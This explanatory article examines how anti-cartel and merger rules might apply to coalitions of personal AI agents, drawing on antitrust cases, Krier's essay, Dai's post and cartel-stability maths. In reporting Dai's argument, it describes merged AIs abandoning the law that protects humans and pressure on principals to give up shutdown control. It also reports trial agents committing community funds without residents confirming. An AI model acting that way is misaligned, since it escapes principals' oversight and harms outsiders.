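# Anti-cartel and merger rules for coalitions of personal AI agents

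## Why would anyone limit alliances between people's AI agents?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its *principal*, in dealings with other people and their agents. It may buy, sell, negotiate, make bookings and, in some proposals, vote. Anti-cartel and merger rules would limit how far these agents may join forces. The model for such rules is competition law (antitrust law in the US), which forbids rival firms to fix prices together and lets public authorities block a merger that would give one firm control of a market.

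If everyone has a capable agent, the agents can often do better for their principals by forming alliances. Rules limiting these alliances might be needed because a large enough one could dominate everyone outside it. But the rules could also hurt people with little power, who rely on alliances to win concessions from more powerful people.

*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that all the major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, have released consumer agents of this kind since mid-2026. Meta's free agent had reached 5 million downloads by 1 October (FitzGerald, 2026, *Zuckerberg's Free AI Agent Hit 5 Million Downloads*), far short of the billions of users that Meta's chief executive predicted within five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*).

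Colville fears a monopoly among providers, the companies that build or run the models behind many people's agents. Alliances among the agents are a separate danger that could arise even in a market with hundreds of providers.

### A town of 1,000 agents

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, each person has an AI agent. The agents trade with one another, vote on town business, and divide the water from a single reservoir. In a dry summer, the reservoir yields 1,000 units a day, or one per person. The agents can make each other offers in seconds and at almost no cost.

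Suppose eighty people need new roofs, and their agents pool the orders and ask roofers for one price. These agents have formed a *coalition*, a group of agents that act together under a shared arrangement but remain separate. Each agent still answers to its own principal and can leave the group if it finds a better roofer.

Thirty other people grow vegetables for sale, and their agents agree that none of them will sell below a certain price. This is also a coalition, of the kind called a *cartel*, in which members agree not to compete with each other, at the expense of outsiders. The outsiders here are the 970 people who buy the vegetables.

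A *joint commitment* is an undertaking by several agents that binds each to act in a set way, often on condition that the others do. Suppose an agent circulates this pledge: "I will vote to reserve the reservoir for those who sign, provided that at least 501 agents sign." Signing early carries no risk, because the pledge has no force until the 501st signature, and at that moment the signatories are a majority. Sharing 1,000 units among 501 people gives each of them almost two units a day. The other 499 people get none. (A real town would presumably have a constitution or a court that prevented thirst by majority vote. The same arithmetic works for milder questions, such as who pays for the pipes.)

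A *merger* goes further: one decision-maker with a single combined objective replaces two or more agents. Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. If u₁ is the function that the first agent works to maximise, u₂ the second agent's, and so on, then the merged agent maximises

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where the weights w₁ to wₙ, which the agents settle by bargaining beforehand, fix how much each principal counts. A grower in the vegetable cartel can cheat by quietly selling below the agreed price. A merged agent has no members left who could cheat. Engineers do already combine AI models by manipulating their internal parameters directly, but it is doubtful whether this produces an agent that reliably pursues a blend of two people's aims, which is what merger means in this discussion.

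Finally, a *size cap* bars any coalition or merged agent from holding more than a fixed share of members, resources or power. A cap of 20% of members would limit the water bloc to 200 agents and not affect the roof buyers or the growers. The choice of measure matters a good deal, because forty people who own 60% of the farmland would easily pass a cap on membership but fail a cap on land.

### What people gain when their agents combine

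The fullest case for letting agents band together is Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal that left both better off, without a regulator. Such deals are rare because of transaction costs, which include the effort of finding the people affected, haggling with them, and enforcing what they agree. Krier argues that personal agents will reduce these costs enough for many of these deals to happen.

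In one of Krier's examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent broadcasts a price for diesel fumes, and a truck's agent compares it with the cost of a detour, then either pays or takes the detour. In another, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond" and announce one non-negotiable price for accepting the pollution. Krier calls the result a "digital union" that can counterbalance concentrated wealth.

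An invented example shows why the 10,000 residents need to act together. Suppose the extra pollution does $300 of harm to each resident, $3 million in total, and is worth $2 million to the factory. The residents ought to win, but if organising costs each of them $400 in time and trouble, none will bother, and the factory goes ahead. If organising costs only a few cents each, the residents win. So in Krier's picture, the coalition makes cheap bargaining useful to ordinary people, because without it the factory would face 10,000 separate parties, each too small to matter.

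Krier also describes a standing version, for homeowners who face a developer. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Like the vegetable growers, the homeowners replace their separate asking prices with one. But the developer needs the consent of every homeowner, so any of them can block the deal, and one joint price may well be lower than the sum of their separate prices. A shopper needs only one grower, so the growers' joint price is higher than the prices they would ask separately. A rule that banned agents from agreeing on prices would treat the two groups alike.

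The essay limits coalitions mostly through charges. Homeowners who keep naming extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a fee in proportion to the price they claim, and a coalition that vetoes a project would have to reimburse the people its veto harms. Krier also keeps the state as a "framework guarantor" that defines property rights, runs the courts that make a trucking company pay what its agent promised, and forbids things that no price can cover, such as releasing a pathogen. Democratic politics decides who initially holds which right (a right to pollute, or a right to clean air), and Krier grants that this choice affects who ends up richer.

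All of this needs a state that the coalitions cannot capture. Krier discusses a version of this problem, crediting the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which people who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later because nobody above them can enforce the promise. His remedies are transparency and automated auditing of government. He also concedes that better coordination might let minorities hold majorities hostage, and leaves that problem to the designers of future institutions. He says little about coalitions that grow until they can rewrite the framework.

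In one field trial, personal AI agents negotiated introductions far faster than people approved them. Cosmos Institute announced the trial, held at a month-long pop-up village in Healdsburg, California, in *Coasean bargaining in the real world* and named Krier's essay as one of the inspirations. It reported the results in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. In June 2026, the village's 239 personal agents held 11,593 negotiation sessions over possible introductions between residents. Most sessions (82%) ended within two exchanges, and the median session behind an accepted introduction lasted 4.9 seconds. The median time from the discovery of a match until both people had said yes was 20 hours, roughly 15,000 times as long.

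The agents' part of the bargain took little effort, but getting human consent was slow. Coalitions could form instantly only if principals let their agents commit them without asking. Some of the villagers did roughly that. In ten rounds, AI personas built to represent residents divided $10,000 of community money among proposals that included 3D-printer filament and a bucket hat, and the residents did not confirm the final allocation before it went on record. Agents in the village also caused a small collective harm without any ill will when each served its own principal and together they used up their shared computing credits. The village did not test whether agents would gang up on outsiders, and agents representing a few hundred enthusiasts at a summer event had little reason to.

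There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that bargaining costs will fall to zero. In *Coasean Keep-away*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show that transaction costs can stay high even when there are few parties and they can talk freely, conditions under which economists have commonly assumed that people will reach an efficient deal. Faster communication would not necessarily remove such costs.

### Why a union of agents might need no law

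The argument for fearing AI coordination starts from the same premise, that AI systems will coordinate easily, but reaches a more worrying conclusion. Its best-known short statement is Wei Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai expects AIs to coordinate more easily and at greater scale than humans can, for example by merging their utility functions as in the formula above.

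Dai disputes the economist Robin Hanson's hopeful argument that humans could live comfortably on their savings in a world of far more capable machines. Hanson compared these humans to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer and so need a place whose inhabitants respect property. He argued that if the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, they would damage their own arrangements by tearing it up. Dai replies that merged AIs have no disputes with one another to settle. They would have no reason to use law among themselves, let alone the same law, and so would lose that reason to preserve the law that protects humans.

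Dai was writing about AIs with goals of their own, but extending his argument to personal agents takes only a small further step. Suppose 501 of the town's agents merge. The people they represent used to need the town court to settle quarrels with each other, so they had a reason to keep it honest and pay for it. Now the merged agent settles those quarrels internally. The 499 people outside still need the court, but they no longer have a majority to defend it with. The argument weakens if several merged agents of similar strength remain, since they would still need some law between them. That is one reason to care about the size of unions as well as their existence.

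Mergers could also put steady pressure on principals to give up control of their agents. An AI is *corrigible* if it allows a human to shut it down or change how it works. Dai also suspects that a corrigible AI could not merge with a non-corrigible one, or not in the same way, and would therefore lose out to AIs that merge freely. If so, a principal who insists on being able to overrule their agent would make it a poor merger partner, and might find that the profitable mergers are open only to people who have given up the ability to shut their agents down.

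In 2010, two commenters on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk, argued about whether a union of AIs would hold together, under a post on Goertzel (2010), *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. One predicted that without a "Monopolies and Mergers Commission" (a former name of Britain's competition authority), the members would grow closer until they fused. They would do this for efficiency and to prepare for future threats, even if no outside competitor forced them to. The union would reject and replace any member that objected, and eventually nothing would exist outside it except perhaps a few things not worth absorbing. The commenter offered biological parallels, such as mitochondria, which live inside cells without having fully fused with them, and considered these partial unions inefficiencies that deliberate engineering would remove.

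The other commenter answered that alliances are not permanent. A coalition's goals are a compromise that its members accepted. When a member upgrades its hardware or rewrites its code, its power changes, so it has in effect left the coalition and must apply again on new terms. The commenter also considered the analogy to biological partnerships weak, because those arose through natural selection among many mortal coalitions, whereas a union of AIs would be one immortal coalition shaped by its members' self-interest.

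Neither of them worked through an example, but the town's reservoir provides one. The water bloc of 501 gives each member just under two units. The 499 outsiders can offer any two members three units each to change sides, which makes a new majority of 501. The two defectors gain, and each former outsider now gets (1,000 − 6) ÷ 499, or just under two units, instead of nothing. The new outsiders can break up this majority in the same way, and the next one too. The second commenter therefore has a point that no majority is safe as long as its members stay separate.

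If the 501 merge first and the outsiders make the same offer, the merged agent compares six units for two of its principals with the 1,000 units that all its principals hold together, and declines. The outsiders can't tempt anyone away unless the two principals kept a right to take back their votes. Shifting alliances check coalitions but not mergers, so the two commenters were in a sense describing different things. How well shifting alliances limit power therefore depends largely on whether coalitions tend to turn into mergers, as the first commenter expected.

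Participants in a later LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether tight coordination within a group threatens the legal system that everyone else relies on. One argued that the ability to coordinate will grow by increments, so power would concentrate gradually and visibly, leaving time to pull back. The same participant argued that even the strong usually find it easier to work within a legal system than to fight it, and that a group that coordinates better internally than with outsiders need not bring the system down in a coup or revolution. Others objected that societies often watch a harm grow and still fail to act, as with climate change, and that parties with hard power have often just started taking things.

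The doubt is fair about coups, and it weakens the most dramatic versions of the fear. But the water bloc doesn't need a coup. It wins a vote under the existing rules, in a town whose legal system still works. Competition law developed in response to a similar problem, because a cartel can do harm through contracts and prices while the courts function normally.

### Three kinds of rule

Competition law suggests three ways to intervene, and each applies to a different moment in the growth of an alliance.

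A *ban on agreements* forbids certain joint commitments, however few agents take part. It would apply to the thirty growers and to the water pledge, which it might cover from the first signature. It should not apply to the roof buyers, and most of the difficulty is in writing a definition that covers the first two cases but not the third.

*Merger review* applies when agents propose to become one. They would have to notify an *enforcer*, whoever detects breaches of the rules and has the power to end them, and wait for permission. Two neighbours who merge their agents to run a shared garden would threaten nobody. If 501 agents proposed to merge, the enforcer would have to predict what the merged agent could do to the rest of the town. It would have to make that prediction before the merger, because the separate agents may not be recoverable afterwards.

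A *size cap* applies regardless of a coalition's purpose or method, so it is the simplest of the three to state and the bluntest. If Krier's factory were upstream of the town and polluting the reservoir, all 1,000 residents would want the same thing, and their best move would be to have their agents name one price together. A 20% cap would allow only 200 of them to do so.

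## Which coalitions does competition law forbid, and which does it protect?

Competition law has always forbidden certain ways of coordinating, mostly between businesses, rather than coalitions themselves, and legislatures have exempted groups they considered weak. For example, the thirty vegetable growers whose agents agree on a minimum price look clearly like an illegal cartel, but in the US they could probably fix the same price lawfully if they first formed a farm cooperative.

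### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between "undertakings" (entities that carry on an economic activity) if the object or effect is to restrict competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement, for instance by telling each other next month's prices. Under both laws, a high price is not an offence by itself, and somebody has to show that two or more independent parties reached some kind of understanding.

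A US court that finds an agreement then decides how to judge it. Price fixing among competitors is illegal *per se*, so the members can't defend it by arguing that the price was reasonable. Most other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*, under which the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Article 101 has a comparable exception for agreements that improve production or distribution, pass a fair share of the gain to consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place.

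Parallel conduct usually escapes both laws. Suppose two growers sell tomatoes from neighbouring stalls at $3 a kilo. Each knows that if she cuts to $2.80, the other will match it within the hour and both will sell about as many tomatoes as before for less money, so neither cuts. This is *tacit collusion*, coordination without agreement or communication, and customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel. Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962) that courts could not sensibly forbid it. A court would have to order each grower to ignore what her competitor is likely to do, and it is hard to see how anyone could run a stall that way. Richard Posner disagreed in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969). He thought that such sellers can choose whether to hold prices up,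 and that penalties would change their choice.

Courts have mostly sided with Turner. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that the large regional phone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The US Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and the customers offered little evidence of an agreement besides the parallel behaviour. The EU's Court of Justice had similarly held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove collusion only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

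If the growers' agents only watch each other's posted prices and match them, they are probably within the law, however fast they do it. If one agent messages another "I'll hold at $3 if you do" and the other accepts, a prosecutor has better evidence than in most cartel cases. It is less clear who made that agreement. A grower who told her agent to get the best price it could has reached no understanding with anyone, and the agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor could not charge it. A court would have to attribute the deal to her, roughly as it attributes a sales manager's deals to a company. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority expects businesses to deal with this in advance. It suggests that firms using language models to set prices test how the models respond to differently worded prompts, and consider adding explicit anti-collusion constraints.

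The UK prohibition on cartels, like Article 101, requires an agreement or concerted practice. The CMA can instead open a market investigation and remedy the effects of coordination without establishing whether the businesses reached any common understanding. That power seems better suited to agents than a cartel prosecution, since it doesn't depend on finding a guilty party.

### California loosens the requirement a little

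In October 2025, California's governor signed AB 325, which amends the state's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act. The text, in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The law makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends.

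Legislators had considered going much further, but they dropped a ban on pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). A California Assembly committee also analysed a draft that covered anyone who priced with a common algorithm and should have known that others were using it for similar products. Under that draft, a grower whose agent ran on a popular model might have broken the law just by letting it price her tomatoes. The final version requires a conspiracy or coercion, so Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* doubts that it adds much to what the Cartwright Act already covered.

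The meaning of "coerces" may matter most for agents. According to the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*, courts may have to decide whether it includes commercial inducements, such as a discount for following the recommended price. A provider that charged less to sellers who never overruled their agents would be an obvious test case.

The larger change is that a complaint in California now only has to include facts that make a conspiracy plausible. In federal court, Morgan Lewis explains, a complaint about an antitrust conspiracy generally has to include facts that exclude the possibility of independent action. The Daily Journal notes that California's new standard applies to every collusion claim under the Cartwright Act, with or without an algorithm, and that legislators meant it as a rejection of *Twombly*. Plaintiffs must still eventually prove an agreement, but once a complaint survives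 the first motion to dismiss, they can demand the other side's internal records. For AI agents, proof of an agreement would be in those records, such as prompts, messages and logs.

AB 325 defines "price" to include workers' pay and "person" to exclude the end consumer of a product or service. The law would therefore apply to three employers whose agents used shared software to hold down wages as part of a conspiracy, but not to eighty householders whose agents used such software to hold down the price of a roof.

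### Buyers and neighbours

Buyers can form cartels too. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), sugar refiners in northern California had agreed to pay farmers a uniform price for beets. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act protected the farmers just as it would have protected customers. When buyers agree to hold down a price, sellers lose money and may also produce less.

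Competition law treats joint purchasing more leniently than buyer cartels. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), about a hundred office-supply shops bought stock through a cooperative. The US Supreme Court declined to hold the arrangement illegal per se, because pooling orders saves money and lets small shops compete with large ones. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines distinguish joint purchasing from buyer cartels by how the buyers behave. Members of a buyer cartel secretly agree on what each will pay and then deal with the supplier individually, whereas in joint purchasing the supplier knows it is dealing with a group. The Commission considers joint purchasing unlikely to cause harm if the members together hold no more than 15% of the market in which they buy and 15% of any market in which they then sell.

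The eighty roof buyers negotiate openly as a group, so they look safe. Their market share is harder to judge. They are only 8% of the town's residents, but they might be nearly everyone buying a roof in a given summer. If the roofers also work in the next five towns, the group's share would still be small, which is why competition authorities spend so much effort on defining markets.

EU competition law may not apply to coalitions of shoppers' agents at all. In *FENIN* (2006), the Court of Justice held that an organisation that buys goods for a non-economic purpose does not act as an undertaking when it buys them. That case concerned Spain's public health service, but the reasoning fits a household buying for its own use. If courts extend it to households, Article 101 would not stop ten million shoppers' agents from agreeing on the most they will pay for eggs. However, the agents' provider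 is an undertaking, and a court might decide that it was the real buyer. In the US, the Sherman Act has no general exemption for consumers, although cases against ordinary shoppers are hard to find.

Neighbours fit the categories least well. Krier's homeowners, who name a joint price to a developer, are sellers, but they don't compete with each other if the developer needs every plot on the street. A US court would probably apply the rule of reason to their agreement. If the developer could build on either of two streets, the homeowners on one would compete with those on the other, and an agreement between the two groups to hold out for the same price per plot would look much more like a cartel.

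### Workers and farmers

US courts at first applied the Sherman Act to unions. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce", and strengthened the protection in 1932. Employees may now strike and bargain together over wages without breaking antitrust law. Congress had unions in mind, and it is unclear whether a coalition that employees' AI agents formed for one afternoon would count as a labour organisation.

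Self-employed people mostly get no such protection in the US. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about a hundred lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was price fixing, although the city had been paying them very little. A courier or freelance designer whose agent joined other agents to set a minimum rate would also risk liability for price fixing. Under the European Commission's more lenient 2022 guidelines, Article 101 does not apply to collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone and whose situation is comparable to that of employees.

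The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gives American farmers a broader exemption. They may market their produce through an association, and agree on its price, if the association operates for its members' mutual benefit, handles no more produce from outsiders than from members, and either gives each member one vote or limits dividends to 8% a year. The town's thirty growers could meet these conditions with some paperwork, without changing the price their customers pay.

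### Why protect some coalitions and not others?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known justification in *American Capitalism* (1952). He argued that large firms are restrained less by rival sellers than by organised groups on the other side of the market, such as unions facing steelmakers or retail chains facing food manufacturers. He called this *countervailing power* and wanted governments to help weak groups gain it when they could not organise by themselves.

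A hypothetical example shows how such a group can help even people outside it. Suppose a factory is the only employer in a town. One resident will work there for $10 an hour, a second for $11, a third for $12 and so on. The first worker adds $26 an hour to the factory's revenue, the second $25, the third $24 and so on. If the factory must pay everyone the same wage, it makes the most profit by hiring six workers at $15 an hour. A seventh would add $20 an hour and accept $16, but the factory doesn't hire them because it would also have to raise the other six workers' wages to $16.

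Now suppose the residents' agents bargain together and insist on $17. The factory can no longer lower the wage by hiring fewer people, so it hires all eight residents who will work for $17, and wages and employment both rise.

But the agents don't have to stop at $17. If they insist on $21.50, the factory keeps only five workers, because a sixth would add just $21. Twelve residents would like a job at that wage, so seven go without. A coalition run for the benefit of the five who keep their jobs might well prefer the higher wage. The economist George Stigler made a related objection to Galbraith's theory soon after the book appeared. He argued that two powerful groups facing each other may divide the gains, and he saw no reason why they should pass any on to the public.

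Some protected coalitions have become the stronger party. A Maryland and Virginia milk cooperative was supplying about 86% of the milk that Washington-area dealers bought when it took over a dairy that had competed with its customers. In 1960 the Supreme Court held that the farm exemption let the farmers combine with each other but did not cover the takeover. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union made deals with local manufacturers and contractors that shut equipment from elsewhere out of the city. The union lost its immunity because Congress had not exempted combinations between unions and businesses.

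In *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (2020), the legal scholar Sanjukta Paul argues that every economy involves a great deal of coordination and that antitrust law decides who may do it. In practice, she contends, the law lets a large firm coordinate from the top down while forbidding small operators to coordinate with each other as equals. For example, a ride-hailing company may set the fare for every driver on its app, but the same drivers, as independent contractors, would be a cartel if they agreed on a fare.

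AB 325 fits her description quite well. *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes an explanation that the law covers only separate firms that share an algorithm, so a business may still use its own pricing tool. The explanation says this limit is in keeping with antitrust's concern for "independent centers of decisionmaking". The law therefore allows the ride-hailing company's software, but it might forbid software that the drivers shared to set their own fares.

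Paul's argument describes what antitrust does persuasively, but it doesn't show that coordination by the weak stays harmless, and the milk cooperative and the electricians are reasons to doubt that it does. The existing exemptions mostly depend on who the members are, and farmers still meet that test when they control 86% of the milk. That was tolerable when organising a cooperative took years. Agents might assemble a coalition of the same size in an afternoon, so an exemption for them would probably have to depend on the coalition's strength relative to whoever it faces, and lapse when that balance changes.

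### Agents that pool their principals' buying power

In *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren expected that software that chooses and buys goods for people would lower search costs and make shoppers less vulnerable to marketing that exploits their biases. They also expected it to combine many people's purchases, giving consumers bargaining power they had rarely had. Pooling also prevents a seller from working out which shopper would have paid more, because the seller sees only one large anonymous order.

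Gal and Elkin-Koren pointed out that software could also act on long-term interests that a single shopper would ignore. For example, it might always buy a small part of a household's goods from a newcomer, so that established sellers continue to face competition. One household doing this would pay slightly more without affecting the market, but a million households might keep the newcomer in business.

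How much a coalition of buyers gains depends on its ability to switch products as well as its size. In *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (2010), Sara Ellison and Christopher Snyder compared the wholesale prices that different US buyers paid for antibiotics. Large drugstore chains got only modest discounts compared with independent drugstores, and only on drugs that had competing suppliers. Hospitals and health insurers, which can steer patients from one drug to another, got considerably larger discounts. Even a large drugstore has to stock whatever doctors prescribe. By the same logic, a personal agent's bargaining power would depend on whether its principal will accept a second-choice product.

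Gal and Elkin-Koren also worried that the companies supplying the software might end up with the power. A few large platforms already had the users and the data, and pooled purchases would make them stronger. A provider that bargains for millions of people could squeeze small suppliers as well as large ones, and it could keep part of the gains.

### One provider behind millions of agents

Under antitrust law, competitors who coordinate through a central party can form a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. The hub is the central party, such as a supplier or a software company, and the spokes are its separate deals with each competitor. Courts also look for a "rim", an understanding among the competitors themselves, because without one the hub is just a company with many customers.

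The classic case is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors and demanded that they require other cinemas to charge higher ticket prices. Each letter listed all eight distributors as addressees, so each knew that the others had received the same demand. They largely complied, which none of them could safely have done alone. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had ever discussed the plan with one another.

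The US case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, applied the theory to algorithms. In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords fed private information about their leases into the software, which used the pooled data to recommend a rent to each landlord. In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and would train its models only on data at least a year old.

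A provider of personal agents could become a hub on a far larger scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) by the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority. The research firm Sensor Tower put the individual shares at 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude (Nolan, 2026, *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*). If the town's residents chose their agents in the same proportions, 464 of the 1,000 agents would run on OpenAI's models and 277 on Google's, almost three-quarters of the total.

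These figures are only a rough guide to personal agents, because they cover AI assistants in general and predate most of the new consumer agents. People also switch between assistants, as EMARKETER reports in *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*, so the 464 residents would not be a fixed bloc.

Suppose all thirty growers use agents from one provider. If those agents raise prices together only because they run the same model on public information, the growers have probably done nothing illegal. A US appeals court ruled similarly in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a case about Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The hotels' customers did not show that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another, and the court held that the licences did not restrain trade.

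The growers' legal position is worse if the provider uses what it learns from one grower's agent, such as how many unsold tomatoes she has, to advise another grower. This resembles the allegations against RealPage. In the UK, the growers might be liable even if nobody told them the provider was doing this. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information.

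A provider might also announce that its agents will no longer offer discounts above 3%. The administrator of Eturas, a Lithuanian online booking system, similarly sent travel agencies a message that it was capping their discounts at 3%. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless it had objected, reported the message or otherwise shown that it did not go along. The court would not presume that an agency had read the message merely because the administrator had sent it. This rule is hard to apply to personal agents, because the agent will certainly have read the message but its principal probably won't have. No court seems to have decided whose knowledge counts.

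The theory is hardest to apply to ordinary users. Millions of people may subscribe to the same agent because it came with their phone, without knowing what it does for others. They would have no understanding with one another, so there would be no rim, even if the provider made all their agents act as one. The provider could still be liable for abusing a dominant position, which requires no agreement, but that would require proof that it dominated a market and abused its position there.

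The French Autorité de la concurrence has so far concentrated on providers. *AI agents*, its summary of the opinion, reports that companies it consulted raised the risk of collusion, which could arise if agents began to take part in price negotiations. The authority recommends using existing law before writing new rules, and watching the investments and partnerships that large technology companies make with competing agent developers. It also wants users to be able to take their data to another provider without losing much, because an agent that has learned a person's history is hard to replace. This last measure would do the most to weaken a bloc of users, since the residents behind the 464 agents could leave it one at a time. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* notes that the opinion is advisory and does not judge whether any company has broken competition law.

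### Coalitions that want votes or land

Competition law protects competition in markets. If the 501 agents behind the water pledge agreed on a maximum price to pay a private water company, a US court could treat them as a buyer cartel. But they promise to vote instead, and US courts have deliberately declined to apply antitrust law to voting.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop people from combining to persuade a government, even if they hope to ruin a competitor. The Court went further in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991). A billboard company with close ties to a city council had benefited from an ordinance that kept out a new competitor, and a jury had found that the company conspired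 with city officials. The Court ruled that the Sherman Act did not apply to the conspiracy. This restraint is sensible, because a court that could punish people for campaigning together would endanger democracy. But it also means that antitrust law does not cover the most direct way for a coalition to dominate outsiders, which is to lobby for laws against them.

Some antitrust scholars have wanted the law to consider political power. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that Congress had feared concentrated industry partly because it could harm democracy. But his remedy was to limit the size of businesses, so it would not affect 501 residents who own no business, or forty landowners who pool their guards and drones to control the road to the reservoir without selling anything. Criminal law covers violence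 and threats, but it generally does not stop a group from becoming strong enough to use them.

Regulators' work on personal agents has the same boundary. On 30 October 2026, the UK's competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), through their shared forum, the DRCF. It explains how existing rules apply to personal agents and how the four regulators will work together. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up letter to ministers in November, they complained that some firms had not approached them early or openly enough. Loosemore finds their focus on consumer harm understandable, and notes that nobody senior in the UK government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. He wants separate norms for agents'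 dealings with public services, so that these do not simply inherit the norms that develop for shopping.

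## Does instant coordination make cartels larger and more stable?

The thirty growers earn more if they all sell tomatoes at $3 a kilo, but any one of them would earn even more by quietly selling at $2.90 while the others stay at $3. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) made this temptation central to cartel theory. He took it as an axiom that if breaking an agreement pays, somebody has to enforce it, and enforcement mostly means finding out who has cut prices. Once the other members know, they can match the cut, and the cheater loses her advantage.

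In theory, if agents can see cheating and react within a second, cheating should be almost worthless, so cartels could become much larger. In experiments, small groups of current agents collude readily, but they also break their agreements and often fail to punish a seller that undercuts them.

### How many members can a cartel hold?

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the standard condition for stable collusion. Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and each could supply the whole market. By colluding, they make a total profit of π per period, or π/n each. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent gets all the customers and earns nearly π that period. In the next period the others cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

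The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what $1 of profit in the next period is worth now. A seller who keeps to the agreement gets

(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

and a seller who cheats gets π once. Keeping to the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, or equivalently n ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Two sellers can collude if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, but thirty need a δ of at least 0.967. Each extra member makes cheating more tempting, because each seller has a smaller share to lose and more customers to take from the others.

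A period here is the time the others take to react. If sellers discount future profits at a rate r per year and the reaction takes t years, then δ = e^(−rt). At 5% a year, the condition gives these limits:

| Time to react | Largest cartel that holds |
|---|---|
| One year | 20 members |
| One month | 240 members |
| One day | 7,300 members |
| One second | about 630 million members |

Suppose the thirty growers' cartel makes $3,000 a day, or $100 for each grower. At an annual interest rate of 5%, $100 a day forever is worth about $730,000 now. A grower who cheats makes about $90,000 if the others take a month to react, and about three cents if they take a second. By this reckoning, the growers could hold their cartel together even if they took eight months to notice cheating.

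The table is illustrative, and real cartels are far below these limits. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that prosecuted cartels had six members on average. In the merger cases where the European Commission worried about tacit collusion, it seemed to think that only two firms of similar size could sustain it. Businesses can often respond to a price cut within weeks, so something other than reaction time must usually keep cartels small.

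Unequal market shares may make a cartel less stable. By the same algebra, a seller with a share s of the market needs δ ≥ 1 − s, so a grower with 1% of sales is as tempted to cheat as a member of a cartel of a hundred equals. New sellers may also undercut the cartel. If the growers hold their price at $3, someone from the next town may sell tomatoes at $2.50. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion can't last if newcomers can enter freely, and shoppers' agents would make a newcomer easier to find. The members also have to agree on what counts as cheating. If a grower keeps her price at $3 but adds free delivery, it isn't obvious whether the others should retaliate.

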